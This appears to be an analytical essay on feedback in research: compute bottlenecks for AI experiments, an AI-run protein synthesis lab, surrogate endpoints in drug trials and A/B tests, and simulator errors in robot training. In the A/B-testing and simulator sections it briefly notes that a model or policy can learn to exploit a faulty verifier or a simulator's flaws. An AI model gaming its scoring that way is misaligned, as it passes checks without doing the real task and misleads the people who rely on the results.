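AI companies spend a great deal on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their R&D compute budgets on experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models they never released. Being able to copy others doesn't remove the expense. MiniMax and Z.ai are not at the frontier, but they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about 42% of all its expenses, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI.

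These figures show that experiments are expensive, but not that more of them would speed up progress much. That depends on whether extra research labor, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of computation. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (a different quantity from the standard deviation). If computation K and labor L have equal weight, effective research effort is

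F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With computation fixed, a hundredfold increase in labor raises research effort about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but only twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computation the companies used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. This gave σ = 2.58, which suggests that labor can replace computation fairly easily. But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable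 from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all.

Their second model counts the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford as

E = x × (research computation)/(training computation),

where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. They assume that research uses a third as much computation as training. A company could then afford only a third of one full-size experiment, but if runs a thousandth of the size are equally informative, x is 1,000 and it could afford 333 of them.

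The assumed ratio of one third comes from a report about OpenAI in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply it to every company and year. Denain and Wu's finding suggests the true share is much higher. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong, particularly the second.

Other work has not settled whether a shortage of computation for experiments would slow AI progress either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this computation as a separate input whose shortage could slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the case for a bottleneck suggestive but the data shaky. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about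 what works in much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and further research could improve their predictions. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that labor can probably replace computation more easily in AI research than in other fields, so a shortage might not slow progress until late in a period of rapid self-improvement.

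Much of the disagreement is about x. If AI researchers learn to get reliable answers from ever smaller runs, a fixed amount of computation will be enough for a growing number of useful experiments. But if the most important improvements appear only in the largest models, millions of AI researchers would still have to wait their turn to run one.

### Protein synthesis by hand and by robot

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other chemicals. Researchers often test mixtures by making a protein that glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness after about 20 hours. The result is objective and fairly quick, but the number of possible mixtures is enormous.

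In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) searched for a cheap reagent mixture for making protein, doing the laboratory work by hand. They began with 11 ingredients. Testing every combination of high and low amounts would take 2,048 mixtures, but a statistical screening design needed only 16. They fitted a model to the results, adjusted the amounts of the ingredients that seemed to matter, and repeated the process. Later rounds combined statistical designs, suggestions from a machine-learning program called METIS and the researchers' own knowledge of chemistry. The work took about 175 hours in the laboratory and cut the cost of the added chemicals 15-fold, to $60 per gram of protein. The chemicals for all the tests cost $8.35, not counting cell extract and DNA.

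Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks then beat this record. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, designed the experiments. Software checked that each design was physically possible, robots carried it out, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. People prepared and loaded the materials and wrote the robots' instructions.

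| | Olsen and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures tested | 1,231 | 29,527 |
| Rounds | 43, some of them in parallel | 6 |
| Average mixtures per round | 29 | About 4,900 |
| Time | 175 hours of laboratory work | 6 months |
| Best total cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |
| Yield in grams per liter | 2.39 | 3.04 |

The cost per gram fell by 40% and the yield rose by 27%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a larger total of over 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and Smith and colleagues count almost 150,000 data points. At the earlier record's price of $1,676 per liter, the ingredients for 150,000 reactions of 20 microliters would cost about $5,000. Robots, plates and staff would add much more. Six months was long enough for over 200 consecutive rounds of 20-hour reactions, so reaction time was not what limited the laboratory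 to six rounds.

Early results for the same mixture often varied by more than 40%. The team reduced typical variation to 17% by improving the chemical stocks and the accuracy of the liquid handling. By the sample-size formula, this improved precision as much as running about five and a half times as many copies of each mixture would have.

Mistakes did little harm. Two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws, including one on which every mixture contained only glucose and ribose because of a unit conversion error. That plate produced no protein and wasted some materials, whereas a similar error in a drug trial could have killed someone.

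The project also shows the risk of relying on cheap tests. The robots screened mixtures on plates with 384 tiny wells, and the best ones went on to larger wells and then to tubes, which let in more oxygen. Of the six top mixtures in the final table, the one with the lowest cost per gram in tubes had the lowest yield on the small plates, and the one with the highest yield on the small plates ranked fifth on cost in tubes. Six mixtures are too few to show how well plate results predict tube results in general, and some measurements were very uncertain. In one round, the team guarded against the problem by retesting a varied group of good mixtures instead of just the top scorers.

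### Can better choices replace more experiments?

Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the earlier record, was not convinced that the AI was better at choosing experiments. *AI杀入科学家“主场”* (Zhang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports his objection that OpenAI's advantage was robots that could run about 30,000 experiments, while students in his laboratory had run 1,231 by hand. He asked who would find the better mixture if both sides had robots.

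Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, explains the result similarly. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he credits the model's ability to run experiments around the clock and share data across a hundred lines of inquiry, not superior intelligence. He also expects automation to shift research spending from 95% overhead to 90% chemicals and produce ten times as much data per dollar. OpenAI also stresses scale, because single biology experiments are noisy and patterns emerge only from many of them.

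The published comparison can't separate the two explanations. After the third round, people improved the DNA and the cell extract, GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues, and performance then jumped. In some rounds, another language model graded GPT-5's designs to decide which to run, but Smith and colleagues could not establish that this helped. Some of the best mixtures had received low grades, and costs also fell in rounds where valid designs were chosen at random.

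How much choosing tests well can reduce the number needed depends on how the ingredients interact. With 21 ingredients, each either present or absent, there are about 2.1 million possible mixtures. If measurements were exact and each ingredient added or subtracted a fixed amount, 22 well-chosen tests would be enough to predict them all. If pairs of ingredients also interacted, it would take 232. If every mixture could behave in its own way, no method could do better than testing them one by one. Olsen and colleagues found that most single additions to their basic mixture did not help and that large gains required several changes at once. That makes simple models less reliable, but 1,231 tests were still enough for a very large improvement.

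Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of trials, because a better guess about what to try saves the cost of testing the alternatives. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its models attached to five targets. In AI research, Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which ideas will work.

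Jewett's question led to a contest at Ginkgo, planned for mid-October to the end of 2026, in which teams of scientists and OpenAI's agents submit mixtures for three proteins and robots test them. A more informative experiment would give each side the same number of trials and compare their best results after 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The AI would be ahead early on if it chose better mixtures, but the two sides would have similar results at each point if its advantage was mainly volume.

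## Early measures in place of late outcomes

Clinical trials are the standard case of feedback that is objective but slow. Even a drug company with unlimited money has to wait to find out whether its drug helps patients live longer. Researchers can get results sooner with a *surrogate*, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that matters. For example, they may judge a cancer drug by whether tumors shrink, long before they can compare survival.

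### Where the time goes in a drug trial

New drugs normally go through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, and Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in several hundred to a few thousand patients over one to four years.

Rentosertib is a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine, the company behind it, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. It launched the Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and gave the first patient a dose in September. The trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports the company's schedule, which breaks down as follows:

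| Stage | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating and following the last patients | November 2029 | 12 |
| Analyzing the results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | September 2030 | 6 |

The latency for one patient is a year, but the whole round takes four years, and recruitment takes up more than half of that. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so each has to find only one patient every four months. Doubling the number of sites, with each recruiting at the same rate, would save 13 months, while measuring patients after 12 weeks instead of 52 would save about nine.

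AI shortened an earlier stage, the search for a drug candidate ready for preclinical testing. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this search takes it 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. Its chief executive told reporters that after that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company identified the target at the end of 2019, so the program will have taken nearly 11 years if the drug wins approval on schedule. Finding the candidate instantly would have saved perhaps another year and a half. AI could save more time by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, because each failure takes a whole trial.

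The drug's Phase 2a trial already used an early measure, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. The trial followed 71 patients for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. The amount rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. A trial comparing deaths would have taken much longer, because patients with this disease typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. It would also have needed more patients, because few die within 12 weeks, while breathing can be measured in everyone.

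### Why correlation is not enough

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main requirement is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. For a treatment W, a surrogate S and an outcome Y,

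P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

If two patients have the same surrogate result, knowing which one got the drug must not help predict who will do better. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, but that alone is not enough.

Suppose half of all heart patients have severe heart damage. Of these, 80% have irregular heartbeats and 10% die within a year. Of the other patients, 20% have irregular heartbeats and 2% die within a year. The irregular beats are harmless, but 8.4% of patients with them die, compared with 3.6% of those without. A drug that stopped every irregular beat would seem likely to cut the overall death rate from 6% to 3.6%, but it would save nobody. If it also fatally poisoned one patient in a hundred, about 7% would die.

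A regular heartbeat fails Prentice's requirement for a surrogate, because among patients who have one, the treated die about twice as often as the untreated. But researchers can learn this only by counting deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

The requirement is also very strict, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic. In practice, researchers often check whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant once they adjust for the surrogate. A small trial can pass that test simply because its data are too noisy to detect the remaining effect.

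Another approach is to compare many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* stresses the importance of this trial-level evidence. It would show that harmless heartbeats are a poor surrogate, because the drugs that suppressed them best would save no more lives than the others.

### How a treatment can help the surrogate and harm the patient

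A treatment that improves a surrogate can still make the outcome worse, even when the two are positively associated. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. It can happen in several ways:

| Causal paths | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Treatment → surrogate → outcome | Nothing, if this is the only path and it works alike in everyone |
| Treatment → surrogate → outcome, and treatment → outcome | The treatment does harm that bypasses the surrogate |
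| Treatment → surrogate → outcome, and hidden cause → surrogate and outcome | The hidden cause makes the surrogate look beneficial when raising it does harm |
| Treatment → surrogate in some people, surrogate → outcome in others | The surrogate improves in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it |

The third case can arise even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to an online service might increase short-term use and reduce long-term retention. Enthusiastic users use a service more and stay longer, so heavy use looks like a sign of retention, but pushing everyone to use it more may tire them out.

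As an example of the last case, suppose a drug raises a blood marker by one unit in the 90% of patients whose health doesn't depend on the marker, and lowers it by one unit in the other 10%, whose health gets worse when it falls. The average marker level rises by 0.8 units, but the drug makes those 10% sicker and doesn't improve anyone's health.

The best-known real example is the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), or CAST. After a heart attack, patients with extra heartbeats arising in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die, and researchers wanted to know whether suppressing those beats would prevent sudden deaths. They enrolled only patients in whom a drug had been shown to suppress the beats, then randomly gave them the drug or a placebo. These are the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

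| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died 2.4 times as often, even though the surrogate had responded in every one of them. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have given a warning either. A trial that measured only irregular heartbeats in ten times as many patients would have estimated more precisely how well the drugs suppressed them, but it would not have revealed the extra deaths.

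A later trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists similar failures outside heart rhythm treatment: fluoride made bones denser but increased fractures, and hormone therapy after menopause improved blood fats but increased heart attacks.

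### Surrogates that held up, and accelerated approval

Some surrogates work well, and the amount of HIV in a patient's blood is probably the most successful. The virus causes the disease, so suppressing it acts on the main path to illness and death. Drug combinations that suppressed the virus also greatly reduced deaths from AIDS, and regulators now approve new HIV drugs based on this measure.

Multiple sclerosis provides a more limited success. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applied Prentice's conditions to patients taking the drug natalizumab and concluded that relapses in the first year were a full surrogate for worsening disability at two years. Using relapses gives a result a year earlier, but a finding for one drug doesn't establish that they would work as well for a drug with a different mechanism.

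Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before anyone has established that it predicts the outcome it replaces. Under its *accelerated approval* program, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

Early measures have a mixed record of predicting whether cancer drugs benefit patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, while 22% had been withdrawn. For most of the rest, the benefit was still uncertain because some trials were unfinished and others had measured another surrogate. A roughly even chance of a real benefit may be well worth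 taking for patients who would die before the final results arrived, but it is a much weaker basis for designing the next drug.

### Combining several early measures

A single surrogate is likely to miss part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the late outcome. They use two sets of data. One is an experiment that has produced only early results. The other is a set of older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, but not the treatment. The *surrogate index* is the average late outcome in the older records for people with early results s and background characteristics x:

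μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's. For example, suppose smaller classes raise math scores by three points and reading scores by two. In older records, each extra math point goes with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 0.6 percentage points higher. The predicted effect on graduation is then 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4 percentage points.

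The method needs three assumptions. The treated and control groups must be comparable, which randomization ensures. The early measures together must satisfy Prentice's main requirement, so if small classes also improve social skills that matter for graduation, test scores alone are not enough. And the link between early and late results must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. If schools have since begun teaching to the test, a three-point gain may no longer predict the same increase in graduation.

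Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the program and followed them for nine years (36 quarters). The program raised the average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues then tried to predict this effect from the early Riverside results and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

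| Quarters of early results | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate | Standard error of the index estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

(All effects and errors are in percentage points.)

With six quarters of results, the index came very close to the true figure seven and a half years early. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice that figure, because the benefit faded.

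With only one quarter of employment data, however, the index gave a precise estimate that was far too low, about 18 of its own standard errors below the true effect. A hundred times as many people would have cut the standard error to 0.03 but left the estimate near 1.1, because one quarter of employment captured little of what the program did. Among people with the same first-quarter record, those in the program later had an employment rate about 5.2 points higher than those outside it, which almost exactly matches the estimate's shortfall. Among people with the same six-quarter record, the gap was only 0.4 points.

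The third assumption failed a statistical test even with six quarters, since people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with similar early records. A gap like this does no damage if it is the same for everyone, because it cancels when researchers compare the treated and control groups. (The taster who adds half a point to every loaf is harmless for the same reason.)

The success at six quarters is also easier to recognize in hindsight. An analyst at the time would have seen the estimate rise every quarter and could not have told from the Riverside data where it would stop. Athey and colleagues sensibly propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments, but an index can be added only after someone has waited for those results.

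### Two weeks in place of two months

Internet companies can check their surrogates against far more experiments. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed were worth launching. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses if few changes are worth launching. For example, if one change in ten is worth launching and the surrogate misses 30% of those, the misses create disagreement in only 3% of all cases.

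*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that effects often change in size over time but rarely change direction. The exceptions include the effects of changing the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules, such as the one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

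The experts also warned that acting on a surrogate can break its link to the later outcome. People who return to an app after seven days may be more likely to be there after 60, but a company that sends everyone a notification on day seven can raise day-seven returns without affecting how many people remain at day 60. This is the same problem as a model learning to exploit a faulty verifier. Past data might not reveal it, because the link was real until the company started targeting the surrogate.

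### When early observations reduce regret

Bandit theory makes the value of an early observation more precise. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, study a learner that chooses among K options, immediately observes one of S possible states, and receives the real result after a delay of d trials. If the link between states and results is a fixed random process, the best achievable regret over T trials is about

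√((K + min(S, d))T),

ignoring logarithms. Without the early observation, the term min(S, d) is simply d, as in the delay bound for adversarial bandits.

Suppose a news site tests two headlines on 10,000 visitors. It sees immediately whether each visitor leaves, skims the article or reads it to the end, but doesn't learn whether they subscribe until 99 visitors later. Observing these three states reduces the bound on worst-case regret from about 1,005 to 224, compared with 141 if there were no delay. Once the site has 99 delayed results for visitors who read to the end, it can use their average subscription rate as an immediate estimate for the next such visitor. With more than 99 states, the early observations would not improve this bound, because learning the subscription rate for each state would take as long as waiting for the results.

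This result holds however the headlines' effect on reading changes, as long as the link between reading and subscribing stays fixed. If that link can change adversarially, early observations don't improve the worst case. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) gives book recommendations as an example of a fixed link. A book's popularity may rise and fall, but the chance that someone who downloads it will read it stays the same.

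The model also assumes that the result depends only on the state, not on the option that produced it, which is essentially Prentice's requirement again. Suppose this assumption is false, and a misleading headline gets more people to finish the article but earns 0.1 points less per visitor. A site that judges headlines only by whether people finish the article would choose the misleading one every time and lose 1,000 points over 10,000 visitors. If subscription rates are stable, waiting for the real results would have added a loss of at most 9.9 points, as in the earlier headline example.

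A surrogate therefore reduces latency but may introduce systematic error, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the wait would otherwise be. If a six-month measure replaces a five-year outcome, researchers can complete ten rounds in the time of one (leaving recruitment aside). They make more progress overall even if each round brings only a fifth of the real improvement that a five-year round would have brought. But if the surrogate favors treatments that worsen the late outcome, as in CAST, the extra rounds do harm faster, and enrolling more patients in each round only makes researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion. Researchers can guard against this by following some patients until the late outcome is known. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are immensely valuable for checking a surrogate.

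## Simulators and the gap between simulation and reality

A surrogate shortens the wait for a result, but researchers still have to treat real patients to get it. A simulator replaces the trial itself with a computer model. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator because the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does, whereas engineers who simulate a robot or a car have to approximate its behavior.

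Even an approximate simulator can improve nearly every property of feedback. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a racing drone called Swift for 100 million simulated steps. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, or about 33,000 steps a second, and crashes did no damage. Each attempt could start at any gate on the track, so the program could practice the last gate before it had learned to reach it. A simulator also records every object's exact position, which makes scoring easy, and lets engineers repeat a trial under identical random conditions.

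In exchange, some of the results are wrong, and running more simulated trials does not correct them.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose a walking robot slips and falls on 1% of its steps, but its simulator leaves out falls. At each step, the simulator then assigns a share ε = 1% of the probability to the wrong outcome. The *simulation lemma* bounds how much such errors can change a policy's total reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

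Suppose each of H decisions earns between 0 and 1 point, and the simulator scores every situation correctly. After t decisions, simulation and reality still agree on at least (1 − ε)^t of the probability, so the average reward at that point can differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over the episode gives

|V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε.

When εH is small, the right side is close to εH²/2, so a task with twice as many decisions can have four times the error. Kearns and Singh's version uses a discount factor γ, and its bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which plays the part of the horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the older bound becomes far too pessimistic for long tasks, because it ends up counting more than all of the probability as wrong. For ε = 1%, the two ways of calculating give:

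| Decisions (H) | Highest possible reward | Largest possible error | Approximation that grows with H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 |

The walking robot shows that the error can be this large. If the robot earns a point per step until it falls and can't get up, it earns 100 points in 100 simulated steps but only 63 on average in reality. Most errors do less harm, because a real robot may recover from a stumble and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

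The lemma explains why a simulator can be good enough for a short task and useless for a long one. To keep the largest possible error near 5% of the total reward, a simulator can misplace about 1% of the probability per decision over ten decisions, but only about 0.01% over 1,000. A better proof can't remove this dependence on the horizon, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from fitting the simulator to be accurate about the things that matter. Another option is to predict the final reward directly instead of simulating each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that errors then can't accumulate across steps, though the prediction can still be wrong.

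### Why optimization finds the errors

The bound applies to a single fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that a learner can lose up to twice as much if it picks the policy with the best simulated score, because the simulator may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one.

Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 policies whose real scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the simulator adds an error to each score that also has a standard deviation of 5. The policy that wins in simulation scores about 73 there but only about 61 in reality, where the best of the 1,000 would score about 66. Retesting the winner in simulation would reveal an error that varied randomly between runs, but this error is the same every time, so the winner scores 73 again.

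A simulator's errors do more harm in training than in picking from a list, because a policy can learn to exploit them, just as it can exploit a verifier's errors. MuJoCo, a widely used physics program, lets solid shapes overlap slightly when they press together, so a simulated robot might learn to push its foot into the floor to gain a little speed that a real robot would not. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, the errors of simulators fitted to recorded data grow as a policy moves away from the one that collected the data. A simulator built from the records of careful drivers contains few skids, so a policy that learns to drive fast soon reaches situations where the simulator has little data to base its predictions on.

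### Measuring the robot and varying the world

The natural first step is to measure the real system. In *system identification*, engineers record how a machine responds to commands and adjust the simulator's parameters θ until it responds in the same way, usually by minimizing

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ(θ)‖²,

where xₜ is the measured position at time t and x̂ₜ(θ) is the simulated one.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, sent the same commands to a real robot hand at OpenAI and a simulated one, and found that the joints moved visibly differently. In the simulated fingers, two linked joints always bent by about the same amount, whereas in the real ones the joint nearer the palm bent first. No choice of the simulator's parameters θ could have fixed that, so they added a simulated tendon and pulleys before fitting the parameters.

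They could not model the cube itself accurately, since its 26 pieces rub, catch and deform. Instead they used *domain randomization*, which trains one policy in many different simulated worlds. The policy maximizes its average performance over a range P of possible parameters:

E_{θ∼P}[V_θ(π)].

If a policy is trained on a wide enough range of simulated conditions, the real world may differ from those simulations no more than they differ from one another. In one experiment, by the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the real value is 9.8) and the weight of the cube from 36 to 158 grams.

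A program chose these ranges. It started with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot, then repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. Training on wide ranges from the beginning was much slower.

The team compared policies on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one orientation after another. The table shows the average number of successes in a row, up to a maximum of 50:

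| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Of the policies in the first two rows, the one with the higher simulated score did five times worse on the real hand. It had an advantage in simulation because the test used the manually set ranges it was trained on. Each real score comes from only ten trials, but the gap is large.

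Variation mattered even more for the program that located the cube from camera images. Without it, the program's estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, which is little better than guessing. Adding variation raised the error in simulation to 6.5° but cut the error in reality to 7.8°.

### Learned corrections and adaptation

For Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues used a small amount of real data to correct the simulator directly. A simulator predicts the next state as f(s, a), where s is the current state and a is the action. A learned correction g(s, a) adds the difference that engineers have observed in reality, so the prediction becomes

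f(s, a) + g(s, a).

The researchers flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds and compared its true movements with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of its position. They fitted corrections for both kinds of error and trained the policy for another 20 million simulated steps. A second round of real flights and corrections brought hardly any further improvement, so one round of learning from real data was enough after the initial training.

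Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. This is weak evidence that it was better than they were, because an evenly matched competitor would win at least that many about 21% of the time. Swift also set the fastest time by half a second. In simulated tests with realistic errors, versions trained without the corrections could not finish a lap, even with domain randomization. But the corrections were specific to the track, and Swift could fail if the lighting changed.

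A policy can also adapt while it is in use. The policy controlling OpenAI's robot hand had a memory, and in simulated tests its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds. When the researchers erased the memory mid-trial, the hand slowed down and then recovered. Another program could tell from the memory's contents alone whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with more than 80% accuracy. The policy had apparently learned to do system identification, estimating the physical properties of its environment without an engineer's help.

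The hand's training on the Rubik's Cube covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience in several months. The real hand completed a full test of 43 moves in two of ten trials and at least half of the moves in six. If all moves were equally hard and independent, a 20% completion rate would mean a success rate of about 96% per move. The hand relied on sensors inside the cube and never completed the test with cameras alone.

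### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Table tennis shows how quickly simulation-trained robots have improved. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) describes a robot that alternated between training in simulation and playing real opponents. It won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. In 2026, Sony AI's robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. It lost both its matches against professionals but took a game from one of them. TechRadar's *It totally blew my mind* reports that Ace's training included simulated games against a copy of itself. Some of Ace's advantage is physical. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, it reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player.

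Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) describes a robot that learned soccer over more than 140 simulated years by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. Before this self-play, the robot trained on drills based on human movements, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026).

Success rates on household-style tasks vary widely. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials. It received a description of the scene's geometry, which probably helped because shapes differ less between simulation and reality than camera images do. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five simulation-trained policies succeeded in 25% of real trials. Its success rate was 40% when putting a banana on a plate but only 10% when hanging a mug on a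 rack, where a small error in position is enough to fail.

Simulated data can be about as useful as real data. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two versions of a policy for a humanoid robot that has to walk and handle objects:

| Training data | Successes in simulation | Successes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 31 of 100 | 8 of 20 |
| 100 simulated demonstrations | 39 of 100 | 7 of 20 |

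The policy trained on simulated data did better in simulation, and the other policy did very slightly better in reality, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Simulated demonstrations have the practical advantage that a laboratory can produce thousands of them without anyone operating a robot.

Starting from a model with general knowledge also helps. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) trained a reasoning model on three sets of simulated tasks. Its success rate on a fourth set, with longer tasks, rose from 0.4% to 39% without practice on them, and to 53% with practice. In a different simulator with a different robot, its success rate rose from 10.7% to 39.9% at picking up objects but only from 13% to 17% at aligning blocks. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model agent the record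 of a successful simulated attempt at pressing an elevator button, and the agent then took less time to do the task on a real robot, though there were only three trials per condition.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, starting with imitation and then moving to reinforcement learning in simulated reconstructions of real scenes. The soccer result fits that prediction, although the physics of a mug on a rack is still harder to simulate than it looks.

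### Simulators learned from video

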